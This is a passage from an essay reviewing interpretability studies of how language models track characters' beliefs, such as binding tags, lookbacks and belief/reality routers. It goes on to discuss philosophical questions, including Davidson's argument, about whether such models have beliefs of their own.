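The most detailed account comes from Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, who worked mainly with Llama-3-70B, a model Meta released in 2024. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" They propose that the model answers in four steps:

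1. It gives each character, object and drink a tag for its place in the order of the story. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink.
2. It copies Bob's tag and the bottle's tag to the token "beer", next to beer's own tag. This links the three together.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it copies their tags to the last token. Attention matches them with the copies stored at "beer" and brings back beer's tag.
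4. Attention matches beer's tag with the token "beer" and brings back the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call an operation like step 3 or step 4 a lookback. Step 3 is the binding lookback and step 4 is the answer lookback. A lookback works a little like a cloakroom, where the attendant gives the guest one copy of a number, pins the other to the coat, and later finds the coat by matching the two. A model that reads from left to right processes the story before it reaches any question, so it is useful to store information in a form the model can retrieve for many different questions.

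The best evidence for the tags comes from copying activations from one story into another. In the original story, the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the right answer was coffee. The other story had new drinks and the opposite order, and its right answer was tea, the first drink. When the researchers copied the last token's activations from the other story into the original after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer in both. At that stage, the activations must therefore have contained something like "the first drink", which the model used to look up a drink in the story it was reading.

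Other swaps tested the earlier steps, with 80 cases for each. The model had answered all of these stories correctly beforehand.

| What the swap tests | Place of the swap | Layers where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Tags for characters and objects | Their names in the story | 20–34 |
| Copies of those tags, with the drink's own tag | The drinks in the story | 33–38 |
| The tag of the right drink | Last token | 34–52 |
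| The drink itself | Last token | After 56 |

The researchers had to hold the activations at the drinks fixed for the swap at the names to work. Otherwise the swap changed both copies of each tag, so the copies still matched and the model's answer stayed the same.

Some stories added that Bob could observe Carla's actions, but Carla couldn't observe his. Prakash and colleagues think the model then uses a third operation, the visibility lookback, to add what Carla did to what Bob believes. When they replaced the activations at a sentence that ruled out observation with those from a sentence that allowed it, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink, if the swap took place between layers 10 and 23. Swapping the activations at the question worked after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, only swapping both worked, which suggests that the two sets of activations have to match.

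It is less clear what the visibility lookback retrieves. Blocking attention between particular sentences suggested that it retrieves the observed character's tag, but a story with only two characters can't settle this. With three characters, none of the three models tested could reliably answer the questions about visibility.

The same swaps worked in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, and a larger one, Llama-3.1-405B. Most of the swaps copied all the activations at a token, so the conclusions don't depend on choosing the right part to copy.

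There are two reasons to be careful about calling this belief tracking. First, each container in the stories is filled only once, so characters are either right or ignorant, and never have a false belief. The researchers repeated some swaps on an existing set of false-belief stories and found similar effects in similar layers, but they call this evidence preliminary. Second, the prompts included the rule that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe. This is close to Butterfill and Apperly's definition of encountering, so the model may have been following instructions that already described something like a minimal theory of mind.

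### Bookkeeping that isn't about belief

Models also use tags for order in passages that don't involve anyone's beliefs. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studied passages about, for example, where several people were born and where they now live. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations at these facts formed a rough grid, with one direction for the order of the people and another for the order of the relations. Moving the activations from one cell of the grid towards another made the model more likely to give the second cell's answer. Large changes along the grid's directions lowered accuracy, while changes along random directions had little effect.

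The link between Bob, the bottle and beer may therefore be an ordinary link between items in a story. The model may still represent belief, since people's memory of who did what also helps them understand what others think. But evidence that the model links these items isn't by itself evidence that it represents the link as someone's belief.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models prompts that listed the contents of seven boxes, described objects being added, removed or moved, and asked what one box contained. If a model updated a record of all the boxes as it read, a probe at the end should be able to tell where every object was. In CodeLlama-13B, such probes were right less than 30% of the time about the objects mentioned. Probes that only had to tell whether an object was in the box asked about were right nearly 90% of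 the time, where guessing would give about 50%. The model seems to collect the relevant facts once it reaches the question.

When instructed to take an object out of a box, the models tagged the object as "removed", regardless of which box the instruction named. This caused no errors in the original test, because each object was in only one box. But Tang and colleagues predicted that it would cause errors when the instruction named a box that didn't contain the object. If a hat is in box 3 and the instruction is to remove the hat from box 0, the hat should still be in box 3. CodeLlama-13B left the hat out of its answer in 84% of such cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Cancelling the tag often restored the hat to the answer.

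The researchers predicted this signature limit from a model's internal workings, which nobody can yet do for infants. The limit might also affect answers about false-belief stories. If someone moves Maxi's chocolate and a model then suppresses the word "chocolate" everywhere, it could give the wrong answer when asked what Maxi thinks is in the cupboard. The error would look like a failure to represent his belief, but it would come from the model's crude way of handling removal.

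### A shared slot and a router

Even a simple record of other people's beliefs has to stay separate from the facts. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for this separation using short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

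The researchers searched for a small part of the activations at a token that controlled the answer, instead of copying all of them. They kept the model unchanged and trained a program to find a few directions in the activations, called a subspace. Copying only this subspace from another text made the model answer with that text's colour.

A subspace trained on questions about belief also changed answers to questions about reality. In most models, it was 89 to 95% as effective on reality questions as on belief questions, and in OLMo-2-7B the average was 87%. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model stores colours in a general "value slot", which doesn't determine whether a colour is what Anna believes or what is true.

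The researchers found the difference elsewhere, at the last token of the question. They replaced a small part of the activations there with the same part from a text about another object in another colour. In every test case, the model switched to the other answer from its own text, for example from the cup's true colour to the colour Anna believed it was. If this part had carried a colour, the model would have answered with the colour from the other text, which it never did. The researchers call this part a router because it selects which of the two colours the model reads out.

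The routers for belief and reality were nearly independent. Substituting one for the other produced at most 28% of the effect. Their most closely aligned directions had a cosine of 0.19 to 0.28, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

The value in the slot can come from a belief the text states or from one the model has to infer, as when Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Switching which painter Carol saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about what the character saw changed almost nothing. But a subspace trained on one kind of belief also had a large effect on the other, 74 to 97% of its usual effect in models without instruction training. Steele and colleagues suggest that the visibility lookback fills the slot when the model has to infer a belief, and that no lookback is needed when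 the text states it.

### Could the subspace be an artefact?

A program that searches for a subspace with a particular effect may find one that the model doesn't normally use. Steele and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Denis Sutter and colleagues argue that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they place no limits on the mapping between the two. A successful swap would then show only that the search was flexible enough to produce it.

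The main safeguard here is an experiment without copying, in which the researchers removed the belief router from an ordinary run of OLMo-2-7B. Accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to 0%. Removing the reality router lowered accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2%, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. The results were similar in Qwen2.5-7B, though it had been less accurate to begin with. So the model probably relies on the routers, at least in texts like these.

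In one check, copying a belief router into a question already about belief should have changed nothing, but it sometimes disrupted the answer in the Qwen models. The texts were also very uniform, built from a few templates, names and colours, and the questions were all about what a character thought, not what she would do.

In the same paper, a probe at the colour token in one Qwen model identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, yet the value slot at that token worked the same way for both. Activations can contain information that plays no part in the operation researchers are studying, so a probe may detect more than the model uses for its answer.

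### Paintings, dreams and hypotheticals

A colour may need to be kept separate from reality for reasons other than belief. A flower may be red in the garden, purple in a painting and white in somebody's dream. The companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), examined nine kinds of context, including beliefs, paintings, dreams, films, the past and hypotheticals. The title refers to the linguist Gilles Fauconnier's theory that understanding any of these involves setting up a separate "mental space" in which things can have different properties.

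Probes could recover the alternative colour in all nine kinds of context. Subspaces trained to control answers about one kind of context also carried over to others, with average scores of 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71 in three models, where 0 is no better than a random subspace and 1 is as good as on the kind it was trained for. These tests covered five kinds of context, not including dreams. Subspaces trained on paintings carried over less well than the others. Beliefs were no more distinct from hypotheticals than from other contexts.

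This makes it harder to say that the router represents belief as such, since a painting of a purple flower doesn't believe that the flower is purple. If much the same machinery separates paintings and beliefs from reality, it may only mark content as belonging to some context other than the actual one. Other parts of the model would then have to supply the rest of what makes something a belief, such as the connection between Anna's belief and what she has seen and will do.

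Shared machinery doesn't rule out a grasp of belief, though. Fauconnier attributes the failure of substitution in belief reports to general rules for using a description from one mental space to refer to something in another. A model that followed those rules could use the same machinery for Lois's beliefs and for a portrait, and still treat "Superman" and "Clark Kent" correctly in both.

The main tests of sharing used models with about three billion parameters, and the first paper found that such a model couldn't reliably distinguish a character's belief from reality when a text mentioned both. Sharing might therefore be specific to small models that haven't yet learned to treat beliefs differently from reality. Larger models also showed a shared value slot across contexts, but the companion paper didn't repeat the full comparison of routers in them.

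### How this compares with registration

The table compares these findings with what Butterfill and Apperly mean by registration. The findings come from different models, and nobody has shown that any single model has all of these features.

| Feature | Registration | Structures in language models |
|---|---|---|
| What is linked | An agent, an object, and a place or other property | Tags for a character, an object and a state, based on order in the story |
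| How it changes | The agent's latest encounter replaces earlier ones | Depends on what the character does, sees or, according to the text, believes |
| Separation from reality | The record can differ from the facts | A router selects the belief or the fact |
| Nesting | None | Some evidence, mostly from single models |
| Two names for one object | One record | Untested |

Prakash and colleagues' tags most resemble registrations in what they link. They connect Bob, the bottle and beer, much as a registration connects Mitch, Charly and Baltimore. But the tag for the first character isn't a person, and it isn't simply a record of words either, because it stays the same if "Bob" becomes "David". Whether it behaves like registration depends on whether "Dana" and "the Fox" get one tag or two when a story reveals that they are the same woman.

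Models can link two expressions that refer to the same individual. Dai and colleagues used passages such as "The CEO lives in Canada. The person living in Canada is female." From the activations at "female", they could recover the CEO's place in the order of the story about 95% of the time, and almost as often when the correct answer went against a stereotype. The model must therefore have linked "the person living in Canada" to the CEO.

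*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) found a similar connection for people and organisations that models know from training. In five models, activations for different names of the same entity tended to cluster, with average scores between 0.66 and 0.8, where 1 means that the clusters match the entities perfectly. Scores were lower when the names were very different. One model scored 0.5 for the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

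Neither study involved beliefs, and complete merging would cause problems for tracking them. In their work on whether language models learn meaning, Wu and colleagues prove that if every expression in a language has the same meaning wherever it appears, and sentences get their meanings from their parts, then swapping two expressions with the same meaning never changes a sentence's meaning. Similarly, if "Dana" and "the Fox" had the same tag everywhere, and a model's answers depended only on tags, the model couldn't predict that Kim will look for Dana in one place and the Fox in another.

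Several studies question whether models rely on order alone. One of them, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), reports that models retrieve linked items partly by position and partly by other means, including the words themselves. Tang and colleagues add that position matters most near the beginning and end of a text. A model might therefore use something like registration for one character in a long story and registration keyed to names for another.

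Updating also works partly as registration would. When Carol sees only Anna paint the cup, she last encounters it as blue. Registration can cover colours, so an observer like Lucky would get these answers right. But a text can also state what Anna believes. In one test, GPT-4o-mini usually dropped a stated belief when the character later saw the cup painted another colour, and went back to it if the text then stated the belief again. Lucky's four principles don't cover statements of belief, so this behaviour goes beyond them. It doesn't require much understanding of belief, though, since a model could follow a rule to use the latest information about a character, whatever the source.

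Tang and colleagues found that models collect the facts only after the question is asked. This matters less for the comparison than it may seem, because the limit on identity doesn't depend on how registrations are stored. A model that worked out Kim's latest encounter only when asked would have the same limit as one that kept a running record.

Having the router doesn't mean that a model represents more than registrations either, because both a minimal and a full theory of mind need a mechanism that separates what Anna believes from what is true. Lucky, for example, has to keep Maxi's registration of the chocolate separate from the chocolate's actual location, or she would predict that he will go to the drawer.

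Nesting would be a clearer difference, since registrations can't nest. Steele and colleagues tested this with texts such as "Ben thinks the cup is blue. Anna knows the cup is actually red", followed by "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace trained on ordinary beliefs controlled these answers 90% as well as it controlled the answers it was trained on. They conclude that the model uses the same value slot for beliefs about beliefs as for ordinary beliefs. But a model could answer "blue" by ignoring Anna and reporting what Ben thinks, so this isn't very strong evidence of nesting.

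A second test avoids that problem by using a story about deception in which the nested belief, the ordinary belief and reality all had different colours. In Qwen2.5-14B, the nested belief had its own router, which had no effect on answers about the ordinary belief. The companion paper found the same arrangement in three families of models for a painting inside a belief. If these results hold up, models can keep one point of view inside another, which Lucky can't do. Models might still have the limit on identity, since a system could nest records about objects without representing how anyone thinks of those objects.

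### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether a model can represent someone as mistaking one person for two. In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues write that their result "does not test referential opacity itself", because their texts never replace one name with another that refers to the same thing. Their finding that belief isn't specially separated from other contexts therefore provides little evidence about whether models treat names differently after "believes".

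Researchers could fill this gap by copying a tag between two runs of the story about Kim, who says goodbye to Dana at home and later sees the Fox go into the warehouse. One run would end with "Kim sets off to find Dana" and the other with "Kim sets off to find the Fox". The researchers would copy the tag at "the Fox" into the run that ends with "Dana" and check where the model then predicts Kim will go.

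They would first need to find which part of the activations holds the tag. They could use stories in which Dana and the Fox really are two people, so that changing the tag should change the destination. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) used a similar procedure for simple pairs of items. It averaged the activations for each tag over half of the items, then used the difference to try to change the answers for the other half. Holding out some names in the same way would help show that the swap works on tags and not on particular words.

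The table gives the predicted answer before and after the swap.

| How the model answers | Kim doesn't know the secret | Kim knows the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Warehouse → warehouse | Warehouse → warehouse |
| Registration keyed to names | Home → warehouse | Home → warehouse |
| Belief as such | Home → warehouse | Warehouse → warehouse |
| A shortcut based on who has heard the secret | Home → home | Warehouse → warehouse |

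If the model uses registrations, the names "Dana" and "the Fox" lead to the same record, so swapping their tags makes no difference. If it keeps a separate record for each name, the swap should change its answer regardless of what Kim knows. If it represents Kim's belief, the swap should change its answer only when she thinks Dana and the Fox are different people.

The swap is needed only for the last row, since the model's answers before the swap already distinguish the other three. A model might have learned that people who haven't heard a secret go to the first place in the story, and people who have heard it go to the second. It would answer both versions correctly, but changing the tag on the person Kim wants to find wouldn't affect its answers.

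The story could also include a question about Leo. Suppose he was with Kim all morning, and Dana has told her secret to him but not to Kim. If both set off to find Dana, Kim should go to Dana's home and Leo to the warehouse. The swap should then change the answer about Kim but not the one about Leo, although the model has read the same story in both cases. This pattern would be hard to explain unless the model keeps the two names separate for Kim but linked for Leo.

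The researchers should make the swap at the end of the story, because Prakash and colleagues found that changing a tag where a name first appears can change both copies of the tag and leave the answer unchanged. They should also try the reverse swap, from "Dana" to "the Fox", in case the intervention simply pushes the model towards "warehouse". If a model matches the words themselves, swapping tags may do nothing, so they should compare the result with a swap of all the activations at the name.

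Researchers should ask the model where Kim goes as well as what she thinks. In one of the companion paper's tests, Qwen2.5-3B had to report an object's colour or use a rule to say who should receive an object of that colour. Changing the part of the activations that controlled the reported colour changed the report every time, but it never changed which recipient the model named. A swap could similarly change a model's answer about Kim's belief without changing its prediction of what she will do.

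The experiment needs a model that answers the stories correctly and whose activations researchers can change. The models that Prakash and colleagues studied had trouble with three-character stories that specified who could see whom, so they may be too weak for a story with Kim, Leo and Dana. Newer models with public weights may be good enough, and the companies that develop the strongest models could run the same test on them.

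## Whether representing beliefs shows that a model has beliefs

In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. Most people would say instead that a dog can have beliefs without knowing what a belief is. If Davidson was right, the way a language model represents other people's beliefs matters for whether it has any of its own.

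### Davidson's argument

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. To believe something, one must understand that one could be mistaken about it.
2. To understand this, one must have the concept of belief, meaning the concept of a state that can be true or false.
3. To have that concept, one must be able to interpret what other people say.
4. Therefore, only creatures with language have beliefs.

Davidson supported the first two steps with an argument about surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, then find that there isn't. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, he reasoned that being surprised involves believing that your earlier belief was false, which requires the concept of belief. For the third step, he argued that people get the idea of an objective world by comparing their beliefs with those of others.

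Davidson was arguing against animal belief. Language models produce language, but that may not satisfy the third step, because by "having language" he meant being able to express one's own thoughts and understand other people's. Whether a model has thoughts to express is part of what is in dispute.

The stories about Kim, Dana and the Fox bear on the first two steps. If a model fails on these stories because it uses only registrations, it doesn't represent anybody as having a belief as such. By Davidson's argument, it would then have no beliefs at all, even about simple things like the capital of France.

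Whether representing beliefs shows that a model has them depends on how much the concept of belief includes. In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies distinguishes a demanding version of the concept, which is needed to pass false-belief tasks, from a weak one, which is just the understanding that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. She also considers an intermediate version, the ability to ascribe mental representations to oneself and others.

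Even Lucky can represent someone as wrong about where the chocolate is, but not as thinking of it in one way and not another. If Davidson's argument requires only a grasp of error, a model could meet that requirement and still fail every identity story. Failing them would count against the model having beliefs only if the concept of belief includes aspectuality. Davidson might well have said it does, since he held that beliefs themselves are aspectual.

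### Infants and the coin in the pocket

Roskies points out that two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". If children don't acquire the demanding concept of belief until about four, they have beliefs before they have the concept. If infants already have that concept, as Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment suggests, it doesn't require language. Either way, Davidson's argument fails on this reading.

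On the two-systems view, a 15-month-old who crawls to the box where she saw her toy presumably believes that the toy is there, but she predicts other people's actions from registrations. She would have beliefs without having the concept of belief, and a language model could too. On the one-system view, she already has the concept, so she isn't a counterexample to Davidson's claim that belief requires it. The evidence about infants hasn't settled which view is right, so whether they are a counterexample is also unsettled.

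A defender of Davidson could also say that infants have only something simpler than beliefs, but that makes it hard to explain why they seem surprised. In an experiment by Karen Wynn that Roskies describes, five-month-olds saw two toys go behind a screen, one after the other. They looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal one toy than when it revealed two.

Peter Carruthers explains surprise without using the concept of belief. A mechanism in your head detects a conflict between "there is a coin in my pocket" and "there is no coin in my pocket". It makes you more alert, widens your eyes and directs your attention to the pocket. The mechanism has to compare the two contents, but it doesn't have to represent that you believed one of them. This seems more plausible than Davidson's account, because changing your mind in response to evidence doesn't generally require thinking about your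 mind. If Carruthers is right, the first two steps of the argument lose their main support.

### More than one passed test

Passing the identity test would show at most that a model represents Kim's belief that Dana is at home and uses that representation to predict what Kim will do. The test does not establish whether the representation is itself a belief. If it is, the model has at least one belief, namely that Kim believes Dana is at home.

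Davidson would also have asked for much more than a correct answer about Kim. He thought that a belief gets its subject matter from its place among a person's other beliefs, most of which have to be true. To have a belief about Dana's keys, a model would need many true beliefs about things like keys, doors and ownership.

Critics object that this holism seems to imply that no two people can have beliefs about the same thing, since no two people share all their background beliefs. In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen suggest a less demanding standard. On their account, a state can be more or less like a belief, depending on how far it is not tied to any particular behaviour and can combine with different goals and other information.

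For example, some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to the smell of oleic acid. Knowing that an ant has detected the smell is enough to predict what it will do. Piping plovers are a little more flexible because they can learn which people threaten their nests, but they always respond to a threat by pretending to have a broken wing. By contrast, a man who believes the sun is shining may go to the beach because he wants a tan, or stay at home because he is worried about skin cancer.

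By this standard, having beliefs depends on being able to use the same information for many different purposes. A model that failed the identity stories could still have beliefs, and passing them wouldn't show that it had more than a few.

### Recognising one's own ignorance

Davidson's first step is about recognising one's own mistakes, but the stories about Kim are about somebody else's. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (March 2026) found that models can be good at one and bad at the other.

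The study tested 28 models with a game in which two teams of two watch objects go into containers. The model is one of the players, and players who leave the room don't see what happens while they are away. At the end, the model learns which player will be asked to name the contents of a container. A correct answer wins a point for that player's team. Before the answer, the model can give up half a point to ask or tell another player something, or it can pass. If the model's player left the room while a teammate stayed, the contents may have changed, so the model should ask the teammate.

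Recent models did as well as the ten human participants at recognising whether a teammate's information was out of date when they had to act without reasoning first. But no model did notably better than chance at recognising that its own information might be out of date.

When the researcher replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, average accuracy on the self-knowledge task rose from 53% to 92%, so the game's rules weren't the main obstacle. When asked directly about the stories instead of being asked for an action, six models were still much better at judging a teammate's beliefs than their own knowledge. They were right 99.7% of the time about what a teammate falsely believed, but only 61.5% of the time about whether they themselves knew what was in the container.

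This looks like the lack of self-understanding that Davidson thought would rule out belief, but there are two reasons for caution. First, several recent models matched people on the self-knowledge task when they could reason before acting. They seem to have understood that their information might be out of date, but not to have applied this without reasoning first. Second, "you" in the game is a character in a room, so a model that forgets to apply the rules to this character might still understand that it could itself be wrong about, say, the capital of France.

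The results show that success with Kim wouldn't be enough to establish the ability Davidson cared about. Researchers would need to test separately whether a model recognises its own mistakes.

### Aspectuality in a model's own states

Another approach is to ask whether a model's own states are like Lois Lane's, with information about something available under one description but not under another. One odd failure of language models seems to fit this pattern.

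Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" didn't learn that B is A. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that GPT-4 made up the names and descriptions of celebrities used in training, and the researchers paired them at random so that models couldn't know the answers from earlier training. One training sentence was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A model that had learned this could describe Daphne Barrington but fail to name the film's director. Other sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne".

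Later work traced much of the reversal curse to the order of words in training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributed part of it to the training objective. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that it persisted in models trained on trillions of tokens. They connected this with Zipf's law, the observation that a few words make up much of any large text while most words are rare. A rare fact may therefore appear in only one order. When they also trained models on reversed text, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, the models did far better on reversed questions.

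But the comparison with Lois is misleading. Lois doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman, whereas the model was trained on a sentence that states the corresponding fact, that Daphne Barrington is the director. The model is more like someone who has learned French from flashcards with the French side up. She knows that *écureuil* means "squirrel", but can't think of the French word when she sees a squirrel. Nobody would conclude that she thinks squirrels and *écureuils* are different animals.

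Models can also usually answer in both directions when the sentence is in the prompt. This and the benefit of reversed training suggest that the reversal curse is mostly caused by poor retrieval. The finding also comes from earlier models, and current models may have learned many facts in both orders.

A better test would use two names for the same person. Researchers could train a model on some documents in which Dana bakes cakes for a living and others in which the Fox is allergic to nuts, with none that link the two names. The model should not object to Dana tasting a walnut cake. If the prompt reveals that Dana is the Fox, the model should warn her. A model that gave no warning, but could state the allergy when asked about the Fox, would be failing to combine its information.

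Passing this test wouldn't show that the model has beliefs. A shop's database can have two records for a customer who signed up twice, and a clerk who notices can merge them. The records are aspectual in a sense, but few people would say that the database has beliefs about the customer. Aspectuality may be necessary for belief, but a state needs something else to be a belief.

### Four standards for a belief inside a model

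In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards, none of which involves the concept of belief, for deciding whether something inside a model is enough like a belief. They reject the argument that a system trained only to predict words can't have beliefs. Evolution selected for reproduction, but people still came to track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might similarly track the truth because this helps it predict text.

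Suppose researchers have found a pattern in a model's activations that seems to mark sentences as true or false. The four standards are:

- **Accuracy:** the pattern is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent results for logically related sentences and for different ways of saying the same thing.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
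- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

A pattern can meet each standard to different degrees, and earlier work shows why meeting just one isn't enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Another team looked for logically consistent patterns, but a pattern that tracks whether most Westerners believe a statement could also be consistent.

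The standard that a model must use the information it represents is the hardest to test, because nobody knows in general how a model turns information into text. One method is to alter the internal pattern that represents the information and see whether the model gets worse at a task that depends on it. For example, a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain should change its advice when researchers make it represent "umbrellas keep people dry" as false.

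The reversal curse is relevant to whether a model is coherent. "Daphne Barrington is the director" and "the director is Daphne Barrington" describe the same state of affairs, so a model that treated one as true and the other as false would be less coherent. But a model can fail to recall a name without treating the reversed sentence as false. To test for this incoherence, researchers would have to show the model both sentences and compare its internal states.

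Coherence also shouldn't require a model to treat two names alike when it has no information that they refer to the same person. We would expect a believer who had been told that the Fox has a nut allergy, but not that the Fox is Dana, to give different answers about the two.

### Predicting a model's decisions from one number

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, from September 2026, looks at what models do instead of what is inside them.

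The researchers used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment will go. For each case, they asked a model for three judgments of probability and thirteen decisions. They then tried to explain all sixteen responses with a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they assumed that

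log-odds of "yes" = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ × log-odds of *z*, with *b*ⱼ > 0.

Because *b*ⱼ is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without such a restriction, a single number could encode almost any behaviour, so a good fit would show little.

Some decisions were the same problem in different words. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if an event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the probability is *p* should accept if *pr* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/(*r* + 1). With *r* = 2, the threshold is one in three. The researchers also presented this decision by stating the threshold directly, and by saying that missing the event is twice as bad as a false alarm.

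For the most capable models, a value of *z* inferred from some responses predicted the others well. These predictions scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they remained accurate for areas and wordings not used to fit the formula. Weaker models were less predictable and often required a higher probability when the problem was worded as a bet. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, asking for a probability provided over 90% of the predictive value of all the other responses combined.

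This is strong evidence of belief according to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with those states predicts its behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use the same view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* to argue that models seem to have beliefs when they invent a name for something new and use it to refer to that thing. Davidson was also an interpretationist, and Roskies notes, in the case of animals, that this makes it harder to justify his extra requirement that a believer have the concept of belief.

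A common objection to interpretationism is that it makes even a thermostat a believer. The models used the same apparent belief in different kinds of decision, whereas a thermostat responds to temperature in only one way. This is close to the flexibility that Starzak and Newen look for. Critics who think a belief must be a particular kind of internal state can accept these results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

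In the same study, the researchers had two models reason about each case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which reasoning the model had written. Some apparent beliefs may therefore belong to a model in a particular conversation rather than to the model in general.

The same method could test for aspectuality. Suppose a Werewolf player plays under two names without the model knowing. If the model has beliefs about the player under each name, researchers should need two numbers to predict its decisions, one for each name. After the model learns that both names belong to the same player, one number should be enough. A model could show this change without representing anyone else's beliefs, and a model that answered every question about Kim correctly might not show it.
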